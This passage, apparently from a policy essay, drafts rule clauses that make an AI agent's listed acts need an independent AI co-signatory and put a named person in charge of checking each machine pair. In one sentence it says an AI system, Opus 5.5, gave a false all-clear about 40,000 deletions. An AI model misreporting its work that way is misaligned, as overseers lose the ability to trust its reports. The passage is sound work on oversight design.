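Two more clauses would put this into the specimen rule:

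- **(l)** The regulator may accept an AI system as the co-signatory for one kind of listed act if tests of the pair meet the standard in clause (h). Neither system may be able to carry out the act alone. The agent must not be able to create, choose, instruct or replace the co-signatory, which must obtain the essential facts from a source that the agent does not control. A refusal stands until a human lifts it.
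- **(m)** A named person answers for each machine pair. They must have the power to stop it, must decide every case on which the two systems disagree, and must check a random sample of those on which they agree. They may vouch only for what they have checked.

The last sentence of clause (m) is there because a person could give a false all-clear as easily as Opus 5.5 did. The retailer's head of legal could not honestly sign a statement that all 40,000 deletions were correct. They could state that the checker had read the complaints register that morning, that the database would delete nothing without the checker's approval, and that they had looked up 100 of the records themselves.
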